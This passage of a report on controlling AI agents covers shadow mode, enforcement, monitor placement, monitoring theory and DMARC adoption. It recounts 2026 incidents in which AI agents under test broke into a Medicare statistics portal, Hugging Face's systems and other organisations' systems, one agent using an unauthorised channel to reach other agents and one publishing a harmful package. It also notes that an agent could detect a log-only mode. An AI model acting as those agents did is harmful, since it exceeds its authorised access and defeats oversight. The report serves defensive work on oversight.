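Sometimes no single run contains a mistake. The main simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues concerns 200 lending agents that decide on applications from two groups. The groups are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning that its members have short credit histories and the agents' estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Leaving out random error, each agent calculates a cautious score:

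score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is how strongly the agent penalises uncertainty. The agent approves the loan if the score is high enough. The check requires each agent to make the same decision for any two applicants with the same score in the same circumstances. Every agent passes on every application.

The score itself puts applicants with thin files at a disadvantage. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, but the simulation's uncertainty level is 0.65 for the one with a thin file and 0.30 for the other. If λ is 0.3, the applicant with the thin file scores 0.305 and the other 0.41. If λ rises to 1, the scores are −0.15 and 0.20. The agents respond to a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans, and λ tends to rise over time. The gap can therefore widen without the agents communicating with each other or knowing which group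 an applicant belongs to.

Over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, but the checks on individual agents recorded no violations. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap across all the agents. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction. This kept the gap at about 5.2 points.

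The researchers describe this as a demonstration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens at real lenders, and they do not claim that Santander uses such agents. The successful monitor also had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the exact gap immediately. But the failure of the individual checks does not depend on the details of the simulation, because a check that treats equal scores equally cannot detect a problem with the scores.

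A real lender would have to wait for the evidence. If approval rates are near 50%, it needs about 1,600 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. A lender with 100 thin-file applicants a week would need almost four months. A 41-point gap would show up after a few dozen applicants, but by then the lender would have been rejecting people unfairly for some time. The lender could find the problem earlier by examining the score's formula during approval review, before using the score.

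### How long it took to find three real breaches

Three incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's unauthorised access can go undiscovered. The agents were being tested rather than in ordinary use, and they ran without some of the safeguards that their developers apply to released products.

| Incident | Access | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
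| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

Because these safeguards were missing, the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would do such things. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are more useful as evidence about detection, because the developers had records of the runs and considerable expertise in interpreting them.

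In the Medicare case, the agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, 84 days passed between the access on 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the government. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The portal holds no individual patients' data, but the agent saw statistics and internal file names that were not public.

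Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents that the Australian government released in November, which show further delays. OpenAI found the access through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed its notice to a mailbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and the agency's security team did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. A better monitor at OpenAI could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to find the access.

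The Australian government's systems had not detected the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Anthropic seems to have found its incidents late mostly because it had not looked for them. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It examined 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months. Anthropic says monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected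 the activity.

Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. A monitor that wrongly flagged one acceptable run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alerts and at most six real ones. Anthropic's staff could check that many alerts in a single review.

In one of the three incidents, a public software registry reacted much faster than Anthropic. Its automatic security checks removed a harmful package about an hour after the model published it there. Even that delay was too long, because 15 real systems had already downloaded and run the package.

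Hugging Face discovered the breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and investigators connected it with Hugging Face the next day. This was a week after the breach had ended.

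But OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating with others through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took an affected system offline, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems.

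IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the breach to a poor response to warnings, and the dates largely support this. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, early enough to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A monitor with a lower miss rate would not have helped on 27 June, because the software had already detected the activity and the failure was in judging how serious it was.

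OpenAI later ran the review system it uses in its products on a set of runs from the incident, and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that wider coverage would have helped. However, OpenAI already knew these runs were bad, and it does not say how many harmless test runs the system would also have flagged. That number could be high in tests of hacking ability, where agents are supposed to attack things.

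OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, for its wider investigation, the company adjusted its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. A monitor's success on past runs after such an adjustment is a poor guide to how well it will detect a new kind of failure.

OpenAI plans to use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, and CyberScoop reports that staff will receive alerts about problems within 30 minutes. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

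### Caught in time, caught late or not visible

The table applies when the company keeps complete logs, the monitor recognises the evidence, and someone acts on the alert.

| Problem | Caught in time | Caught late | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised renewal that the agent's credentials allow | By a check before payment that sees the task and the missing invoice | By a review after the run, or a clerk matching payments to invoices | To a check of only the credential, vendor and amount |
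| Leak that is complete once someone reads it | By a check before sending, or by live monitoring if the agent makes earlier attempts | By any review after the first person has read it | To a monitor that cannot tell what the recipient may see |
| Gradual change in behaviour | By comparison with a fixed baseline, if measurable changes come before the harm | By a monitor that waits for prohibited actions | To a monitor whose baseline moves with the agent |
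| Correct access with a wrong business result | By a check against outside records, if they already exist | By reconciliation, complaints or audits | To a monitor that reads only the run |
| Agents that discriminate only in total | By measuring the gap across all agents, so far shown only in simulation | By comparing approval rates once there are enough applicants | To checks on single agents or single decisions |

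## Shadow mode, in which a rule is evaluated but not applied

A check that can hold the invoice agent's payments will sometimes hold payments the company wants. Shadow mode lets the company look for such mistakes before they disrupt any work. In this mode, software evaluates a rule on live activity and logs the verdict without applying it. Vendors also call this observe, log-only or dry-run mode. For example, the company might use shadow mode to test a rule that blocks payments without an approved invoice. If the agent renews the subscription without one, the software will log a denial, but the payment will still go through.

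### Shadow mode and shadow deployment

Shadow mode tests a rule, whereas a shadow deployment tests the agent itself by recording the actions it proposes without carrying them out. For example, the agent proposes payments for real invoices while a clerk pays them as before, and somebody compares the two sets of payments. The agent cannot pay anyone by mistake in a shadow deployment, but under a rule in shadow mode it can do as much damage as it could without the rule.

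In shadow deployment, an agent that tries to make a payment never gets a real confirmation, so the run either ends there or continues from an invented result. The method therefore works better for tasks that end in one important action than for tasks with many. Neither shadow mode nor shadow deployment is related to "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval.

In the shadow mode of AI Agent Assembly, an open-source system that controls agents, an agent's payments and emails still take effect, and the software discards only its own verdicts. *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, part of the system's documentation, misleadingly compares this to rolling back a database, which undoes a set of changes. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* is clearer about the risk. Wazuh's Lumen software checks how staff use AI tools, and in its monitor mode a secret key that someone types into a prompt still reaches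 the AI provider.

The table shows what happens to the four verdicts that AI Agent Assembly's software can return, with examples from the invoice agent.

| Verdict | Under enforcement | In shadow mode | Example in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead | The agent pays an approved invoice |
| Deny | The software blocks the action and returns an error | The action goes ahead, and the log records a denial | The agent pays for the renewal |
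| Redact | The software removes sensitive data before passing the rest on | All the data goes through, and the log records that a redaction rule matched | The agent receives a password that appears in an email |
| Require approval | The action waits for a person | The action goes ahead without anyone being asked, and the log records the missing approval | The agent pays a new vendor that nobody has checked |

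### The two LOG_ONLY settings in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a gateway that receives agents' tool calls and a policy engine that decides whether to allow them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a company can apply the LOG_ONLY setting to the whole engine or to a single policy.

If the whole engine is set to LOG_ONLY, it still decides whether to allow each request, but the gateway does not enforce those decisions. No policy can stop anything, including policies that were blocking payments the day before. This suits a company introducing its first set of policies. It would be a dangerous way to test one new rule on an agent already in use, because it would also switch off the agent's existing limits.

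A policy affects the agent only if the policy is active and its engine is on ENFORCE. To test one rule, the company can therefore leave the engine on ENFORCE and set only the new policy to LOG_ONLY. Suppose an active policy blocks payments above $10,000, and the company is testing the rule that blocks payments without an approved invoice. The gateway will block a $12,000 payment under the active policy. A $400 renewal without an invoice will go through, and the log will show that the new rule would have denied it.

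Policies that grant permission need more care. An AgentCore engine allows a request only if at least one active policy permits it and none forbids it, so a policy on LOG_ONLY cannot grant permission. These rules imply that if a company set the engine to ENFORCE and every policy to LOG_ONLY, hoping to watch without interfering, the gateway would refuse every request.

The two settings also produce different evidence. With the engine on LOG_ONLY, the company can see what its active policies would have decided together. For a single policy on LOG_ONLY, AWS counts matches and decision flips. A match is a request that the policy applied to. A flip is a request whose final decision would have been different if the policy had been active. If the invoice rule matches 40 payments in a week and 25 of them are above $10,000, only 15 count as flips, because the active limit already blocks those 25. If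 the company has switched tracing on, it can look up individual matches and flips in the gateway's traces, which are detailed records of each request.

AWS recommends flips as the main signal for deciding when to make a policy active, and says that a sustained zero means activation "will not block current traffic". A zero may mean that the rule fits the agent's work well, or that it checks the wrong field and never matches anything. The test period may also have contained none of the work the rule covers, such as year-end payments. The company can check for a broken rule by sending a few test requests that the rule should deny. Evaluations that the engine did not complete could also hide some flips, and AWS has a separate measure for these.

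A LOG_ONLY policy can also show zero flips because of policies the company has not yet activated, since AWS compares each LOG_ONLY policy with the active ones but not with other LOG_ONLY policies. Suppose no active policy permits payments abroad, and the company has two LOG_ONLY drafts, one that would permit them and one that would forbid any above $5,000. The second draft will show no flips because the gateway already refuses every payment abroad. This does not predict how many payments it would block once the first draft is active.

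Shadow mode can also help a company set a threshold. Some AgentCore policies, called guardrails, use a classifier that scores how confident it is that, for example, a message contains violent content. AWS suggests starting with a plausible threshold such as 0.7 and collecting scores from real traffic for days or weeks. If the company has no labelled examples, it can have people label samples of requests with high, middling and low scores before it settles on a threshold. Reading the low-scoring requests can reveal harmful ones that the guardrail would miss.

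A classifier can leave shadow mode without gaining the power to block requests. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a research system in which a classifier can send a request to a person but cannot deny it. Only a fixed set of rule violations can lead to an automatic denial.

### Knowing which mode is on

These settings are easy to misread, and several products have more than one. In Wazuh's Lumen, a rule blocks something only if the policy is set to block and the employee's computer is in enforcing mode. By default, the policy only logs and the computers only monitor, so changing just one of the settings has no effect. In version 2.10.0 and earlier, the monitoring setting applied to only one part of the software on each computer. Four other parts, including the browser extension, still redacted and blocked if the policy was set to do so. A company using those versions could have been enforcing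 rules that it thought it was only testing.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for a company's traffic to AI models. The gateway reports both the saved version of a policy and the version in force, which makes it easier to notice that a change has not yet taken effect. AI Agent Assembly shows shadow verdicts in a separate log view rather than its ordinary one, so that they do not mix with real verdicts. An administrator who does not know about the separate view could conclude that a new rule never matches anything.

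### What shadow logs can establish

A shadow log is most useful for finding rules that would block legitimate work. If the invoice rule would have denied 60 payments, and a clerk finds that 50 were monthly rents that never come with an invoice, the company can add an exception before enforcing the rule. A log can also reveal a rule that matches too broadly, such as one that treats every 16-digit number as a payment card number.

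Shadow mode can also show whether a new limit would cut off access immediately. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* can limit usage over a period, and a new limit counts usage since the period began. If administrators switch on a monthly limit on the 20th, a team that has already exceeded it may lose access immediately. The gateway therefore lets them test a draft limit against current usage first.

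Somebody still has to read the entries, because a denial of legitimate work does not always mean the rule is wrong. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six language models with simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and infrastructure. One test was a legitimate request to check a single logging setting, which the models should have been able to do without breaking a rule. DeepSeek V3.2 found the setting, then requested the entire configuration, which triggered a rule against exposing secrets. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a false positive, since nobody was trying to leak anything. A company might reasonably keep the rule and change the agent, because the agent did not need the rest of the configuration.

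The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of 3,887 legitimate runs. On the same tasks with the same rules, the rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It also rose from 1.8% with neutral instructions to 7.7% with instructions that encouraged the models to use their tools. Evidence from shadow mode therefore applies to a particular configuration of the agent, just as an approval does. If the company changes the model, it should expect different conflicts and repeat the test.

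A shadow log cannot show a rule's miss rate, because the log omits bad actions that the rule does not match. For example, a rule that checks only the vendor and the amount would not match the bad renewal, so the log would not include it.

### Why the forecast ends at the first denial

Shadow logs are less reliable for predicting the effects of enforcement, because a denial would have changed what the agent did next. Suppose the invoice agent pays for the renewal in shadow mode, receives a confirmation, downloads the new contract, sends the vendor a signed copy and schedules next year's payment. All four of the agent's actions break a rule, so the log records four denials. Under enforcement, the agent would have received an error instead of a confirmation, and there would have been no contract to download.

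Nobody can tell from the log what the agent would have done if it had received that error. It might have stopped, asked the manager in accounts, or asked a purchasing agent to buy the subscription instead. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto unanticipated paths. A redaction or a request for approval can also change the rest of the run. In shadow mode, the agent may use data that redaction would have removed, or finish a job that a person would have refused to approve.

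Verdicts in shadow mode can be accurate. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests a fixed-rule checker on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 recorded runs. The checker gave the same verdict on every call whether it judged the finished run or simulated a check before each call. Fixed rules should produce this consistency, but a checker that relies on a language model may be less consistent. The simulated checks did not stop any calls, so the test could not show how the runs would have continued if they had.

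Suppose a company tests a rule in shadow mode on 10,000 runs, and the log records 1,500 denials across 300 of them. Only the first denial in each run describes a situation that the agent would also have reached under enforcement. The other 1,200 came after the point at which enforcement would have changed the run, so 1,500 is not a reliable estimate of how many actions enforcement will block.

The 300 first denials are a reasonable estimate of how many runs would trigger the rule, about 3%. The total number of denials could be quite different from 1,500 once the rule is applied. There would be 300 if every agent stopped after its first denial, and 6,000 if every agent repeated the blocked action 19 times before giving up. The log would also show 300 denials if every agent found another route that the rule did not cover, but then the rule would have prevented nothing.

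Even the 3% is a good estimate only if the work stays the same. A month of invoices from domestic vendors is a poor guide to a month in which the company starts buying from abroad. The estimate also assumes that one run does not affect the verdicts in another, but with a daily limit, earlier payments count against later ones. Suppose the limit is $100,000, the agent has already paid $95,000, and the next two runs propose payments of $50,000 and then $4,000. Under enforcement, the software blocks the $50,000 payment and allows the $4,000 one, because the total is still $95,000. In shadow mode, the $50,000 payment goes through and raises the total to $145,000, so the log records denials for both payments. The $4,000 denial is the first in its run, but it would not have happened under enforcement.

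### An experiment with the same tasks in three modes

Cartagena and Teixeira compared shadow mode with enforcement. They ran tasks designed to make models misuse sensitive data, using three modes: without monitoring, with software that only logged violations, and with software that blocked forbidden tool calls and redacted personal data. Each model ran about 250 times in each mode with neutral instructions.

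Logging made no detectable difference to the models' behaviour. For every model, the share of runs without a forbidden call was within 2.7 percentage points of the share when unmonitored. This is unsurprising, because the instructions, tools and responses were the same with and without logging, and the models had no way to know about it.

Blocking made no detectable difference to that share either. The largest gap was 4.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira report finding no deterrent effect, but their measure could hardly have detected one, because it records only whether a run contains a forbidden attempt. A model had no sign of the blocking until the software refused a call, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt.

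The result is more useful as support for counting first denials. In these tests, about as many runs reached a forbidden call under enforcement as in shadow mode, within the experiment's margin of error. The runs were short and the tools were simulated, so this may not hold for an agent that works for hours. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models stopped or tried something else after a refusal.

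Enforcement reduced how often a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its answer. The reduction ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 points for GLM-4.7. A company could not have measured this benefit from a shadow log, because in shadow mode the models still received the data and could reveal it.

An agent can sometimes detect shadow mode. When a user starts a coding agent in AI Agent Assembly's observe mode, the software puts a setting in the agent's environment so that other tools can display a notice. An agent that can read its environment could learn from this setting that no rule will stop it. This report has no evidence that agents exploit this, but a company would get a fairer test by hiding the mode.

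### Delay, approvals and complaints

Some drawbacks of a rule appear only when the company applies it. Suppose the rule in the example required a person's approval for the 300 runs instead of denying them, and the runs took place over 30 days. From the log, the company could estimate about ten requests a day. It could not tell how long people would take to answer, how many requests they would approve, or whether they would still read them carefully by the end of the month. If most requests arrived on the last two days, payments could be late even though the daily average looked manageable.

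Shadow mode can measure how long the software takes to evaluate a rule. AWS evaluates LOG_ONLY policies before it returns a response to the agent, so a company could notice a slow policy before enforcing it. AI Agent Assembly reports no measurable difference in performance between its two modes but publishes no measurements. Neither example covers the time an agent spends waiting for a person or looking for another way to do its task.

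Users have little reason to complain about a rule that never interrupts them. Wazuh shows administrators how many interactions a computer's policy would have blocked in the past 24 hours. Wazuh calls this number "the measured cost of the decision" to start enforcing, and advises reading it first. The number is useful, but it doesn't show whether a block would have prevented a serious leak or lost an employee an afternoon's work.

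Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new policies in a mode that only flags violations, then checking the results against a representative sample of runs before enforcing them. That should remove the most obvious mistakes. To learn how agents and people respond to a denial, the company has to apply the rule somewhere, perhaps to one agent or one team at first.

### Email rules that never leave monitoring

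Email provides a longer history of what organisations do after putting a rule in a kind of shadow mode. A forger can put another organisation's domain in the "From" line of an email. DMARC, a standard for detecting this, lets a domain's owner publish a record telling receiving mail servers how to treat messages that fail its checks. The owner can ask them to reject such messages or quarantine them, usually in a spam folder. With the setting "p=none", the owner expresses no preference, so a forged message may arrive as if there were no DMARC record.

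The owner can also ask for reports, which may show that the company's own newsletters fail the checks because an outside supplier sends them. The owner can fix the problem and then ask for failing messages to be rejected. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*, from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, says that owners who can see the effects of their policies are more willing and able to use quarantine and rejection.

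*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, uses "monitoring mode" only for domain owners who publish p=none, receive reports and use them to correct their email. If an owner publishes p=none but never asks for reports, the rule has no effect and the owner learns nothing from it. As an intermediate step, an owner can mark a rejection policy as a test to request that receiving servers quarantine failing messages instead of rejecting them.

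Several companies that sell email-security products counted DMARC records in 2026. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard scanned about 5.5 million. *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) covers the top 100,000, and Lilley (2026), who works for Red Sift, reports on 5,000 domains of large US organisations. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* uses public daily measurements of the top million.

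| Count in 2026 | Domains examined | Share with a DMARC record | Share of those records that do not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMARCguard, February | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| EasyDMARC, early in the year | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| Berezin, July | 1 million | About 46% | 53.1% |
| Chenard, August | 100,000 | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Lilley, August | 5,000 | 89.5% | 32.5% |

The table counts both quarantine and rejection as enforcement. Berezin also requires the policy to apply to all failing messages, so his last figure includes some owners who enforce only partly. The counts agree fairly well for similar kinds of domain. More than half of the records in the three broadest counts lack full enforcement, compared with about a third among the most popular domains and large US organisations.

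The share of domains that never move past monitoring is unknown, because none of these counts tracks individual domains over time. DMARCguard describes its 57.9% as such domains, but a single scan cannot establish this, since some owners may have published their records only the week before.

The number of valid DMARC records grew from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in early 2026, according to an EasyDMARC press release carried by Eagle Country. DMARC Report gives the number that enforced as 233,249 and 411,935 for the same dates, so the enforcing share barely changed, from 44.5% to 43.9%. These totals could mean that many owners moved to enforcement while newcomers took their place at p=none, or that most owners stayed where they started.

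Over a longer period, enforcement has become much more common. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that 76% of the valid records among the top million domains were at p=none in January 2017, and about 7,300 domains enforced. Berezin's figures imply that about 215,000 did in July 2026, although he used a different list of popular domains. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found 49.7% of records at p=none in a broader scan, in which only 3% of domains had a record. Progress since then looks slow, and Berezin found that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his July count.

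The clearest sign of neglect is how many domains have the same minimal DMARC record. Berezin found 58,064 domains whose record contained only the version of the standard and p=none, and another 32,682 with the same record minus the final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of all the DMARC records he found, and none of them turns on the reports that would help the owner decide whether to enforce. Berezin links such records to rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 for organisations that send bulk email. The rules required a DMARC record but not enforcement, and many owners did only what was required.

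A company testing rules for its agents has a stronger reason than a domain owner to move from monitoring to enforcement, because an agent's mistaken payment costs the company its own money, while forged email often harms the people who receive it. But the company has weaker evidence of what enforcement would block. A mail server judges each message separately, so DMARC reports can give a domain's owner a fair idea of which legitimate messages rejection would stop. A shadow log offers a comparable forecast for an agent only up to the first action in each run that the rule would have denied.

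## Enforcement, and why many organisations stop short of it

Enforcement means applying a verdict so that it changes an action's outcome. Once the company takes its invoice rule out of shadow mode, the software will refuse the renewal payment instead of only logging a denial and letting it through. TechRadar's *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the security company Morphisec, lists four ways to enforce a verdict: blocking an action, narrowing what the agent can reach, holding an action for approval, and stopping the agent partway through. The piece describes choosing among them as most of the work of enforcement.

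### Four ways to change an outcome

Blocking would stop the renewal before any money left the company. The agent would receive an error and choose its next step. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This helps if the agent can finish the job without the sensitive data it asked for, but not if the company objects to the purpose, because the agent may pursue the same purpose in another way. Wrong blocks also create work. If the rule refuses the monthly rent, somebody has to notice, pay it by hand and correct the rule. OpenAI therefore wants operators to know which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

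The company could instead narrow the agent's access, for example by removing the signing service from the vendors it can pay. Narrowing can prevent harm that an approval step would miss. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. If a person approves each reply, the agent can't send a bad one, but it has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route. The TechRadar piece calls narrowing the most durable option and the hardest to configure. When the signing service sends a genuine invoice, the agent won't be able to pay it, and someone will want to restore its access. OpenAI prefers a temporary grant to a permanent one in such cases.

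Holding a payment for approval suits questions that software cannot settle, such as whether the company wants to keep the subscription. The manager in accounts could answer in a minute, but the payment waits until they see the request. Holding also limits what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. If the agent makes 40 payments a day, requiring approval above $2,000 instead of relying on the $10,000 limit would cut the most it could misdirect in a day from $400,000 to $80,000.

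Terminating the run prevents every later action but cannot reverse a payment already made, and it may leave work half finished. If the software stops the invoice agent after it has paid a vendor but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may pay the vendor again. Oswal and Cadeddu built a kill switch that their system checks every time an agent requests an action. Once the switch is on, the agent loses its authority at its next request, even if its credential has not expired. They kept the check fast because operators hesitate to use a slow switch.

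OpenAI's guide places these decisions at different points in a task. At the start, software verifies the agent and ties the task to a permitted scope. During the work, it compares each consequential action with that scope, the current policy and any approval the action needs. When the task ends, the temporary authority expires and someone reviews the lasting effects. If something goes wrong, the company should withdraw only as much authority as it must to contain the problem, and confirm that any work the agent handed to others has stopped too. After the renewal, for example, the company might withdraw only the agent's authority to pay the signing service. A company that can only switch off the whole agent may hesitate to do so at month end, when suppliers are waiting to be paid.

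### Where the check should sit

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a limit in the payment system applies to every payment, whether the request comes from a tool call, a script or a helper agent, while a check in the harness covers only the calls that pass through it. Schneider (2000) similarly points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a rule against sending messages works only if its writers have identified every way to send one. However, the payment system may not have information about the task, so a company might check the amount there and the purpose at a gateway.

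The check should also run outside the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu describe checks inside the agent's own process as the most common and structurally the weakest. A fault that affects the agent can also affect the check, and the same team changes both under the same deadlines. Schneider requires the same separation, because a program can defeat a monitor if it can alter the monitor's rules or its record of the run. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell an external check, accept that an internal one is enough when the agent has a few fixed actions, works within one organisation, and nobody ever has to prove to outsiders what it did.

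OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a coding agent asked to fix a bug. The project contains a hidden instruction to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may follow the instruction and propose the change, but the project's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent has no authority to put code into production. A model that reviews the agent's work could also have flagged the change. OpenAI treats such a review as advisory if it can only recommend escalation, and says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

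### When the check itself fails

When a check stops responding, a company can let every action through (failing open) or refuse every action (failing closed). Oswal and Cadeddu chose to fail closed, so their check must be as reliable as the most critical agent it controls. If a check fails open, an attacker who can overload it can switch the rule off.

A company can choose whether to fail open or closed for each type of action. Suppose the check is down for two hours, during which the invoice agent would make ten payments. Failing closed delays ten vendors by two hours, which few will notice, while failing open exposes up to $100,000. Failing closed is clearly better for payments. The company could reasonably fail open for purchase-order lookups, which change nothing, provided the records are not sensitive.

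A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu found that a component meant to verify their system's records had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company can guard against this by regularly submitting a harmless test payment that the rule should refuse, and raising an alarm if it goes through.

### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Even a perfectly reliable, well-placed check cannot enforce every rule. Schneider considered monitors that see only the run so far, including the step the program is about to take, and that can only halt the program. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen.

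Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and P(σ) for the statement that the run obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ:

not P(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, not P(σ[..i]τ)

In words, every run that breaks the rule does so by some definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can put it right.

"Never pay without an approved invoice" is a rule of this kind. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. For the invoice rule, the monitor would start in a state that refuses payment and leave that state when an approved invoice arrives.

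A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Pay every approved invoice" by halting the agent. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so no step makes the violation final, and halting the agent would only ensure that it never pays. With a 30-day deadline, the violation does become final when the deadline passes, but the monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is halted. Companies need another remedy for omissions, such as a clerk who looks for unpaid invoices.

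Information leaks are also difficult to block because a monitor cannot always identify them from a single run. Suppose an IT support agent writes "the team structure is under review" in a reply. The sentence gives away a planned reorganisation if the agent writes it only after reading about the plan, but reveals nothing if the agent writes it in every reply. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no replies after the agent has read certain documents, but this will also block harmless ones.

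Schneider also considered monitors that report an error and let the program try something else. That option does not extend the range of rules a monitor can enforce, so the limit also applies when a monitor blocks an action but leaves the agent running.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it may suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require that the monitor's output always obeys the rule, and that the monitor leaves runs that already obey it effectively unchanged. Such a monitor can let the program proceed as if a series of actions had been accepted, hold them back until the series is complete and acceptable, and then carry them out.

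Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent usually pays before writing the entry. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either refuse the payment or risk allowing one that never gets an entry. An editing monitor can hold the payment, tell the agent it has gone through, and release both the payment and the entry once the agent writes the entry. Ligatti and colleagues proved that editing monitors can enforce any reasonable rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. This covers every safety property and many rules about complete transactions.

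The technique fails when the agent needs a real response from outside. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because there will be no reply. The same is true of a payment if the agent needs the bank's confirmation for its next step. A monitor also can't insert an action without the necessary credentials, and giving it a payment credential would create another piece of software that can spend the company's money.

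### How many companies can stop an agent

Many companies lack even simple ways to stop an agent, so theory is not what holds most of them back. In TechInformed, Frank Balonis, head of security at Kiteworks, summarises the company's survey for its 2026 forecast. Between 56% and 59% of organisations had monitoring, human involvement in decisions, or limits on the data their AI receives. Only 37% to 40% had what he calls containment, which covers limits on the purposes an agent may serve, kill switches and network isolation. In the survey, 63% could not enforce purpose limits, 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate an AI system from the wider network.

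Kiteworks surveyed 225 leaders in security, IT, compliance and risk across 10 industries and 8 regions. The company sells software for controlling how organisations share and use private data, and Balonis recommends controls on that sharing and use. His division between watching and stopping is also imprecise, because a person who must approve an action can prevent it. Some of the organisations with human involvement therefore already enforce something. If 55% cannot isolate a system, 45% presumably can, which is above his range for containment. Kiteworks' forecast, *Data Security & Compliance Risk*, says every organisation had agents on its roadmap, but some may not have had any in use that needed a kill switch.

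In a later survey, Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), 30% of 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026 had formally deployed a kill switch. This does not show a decline from the earlier survey's 40%, because the respondents were different and "formally deployed" is a stricter test than being able to stop an agent. Only 64% of respondents had AI in production, so up to 47% of those could have a kill switch. By either survey, probably more than half of the organisations that use AI would struggle to stop an agent quickly.

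### Why companies stay in observation

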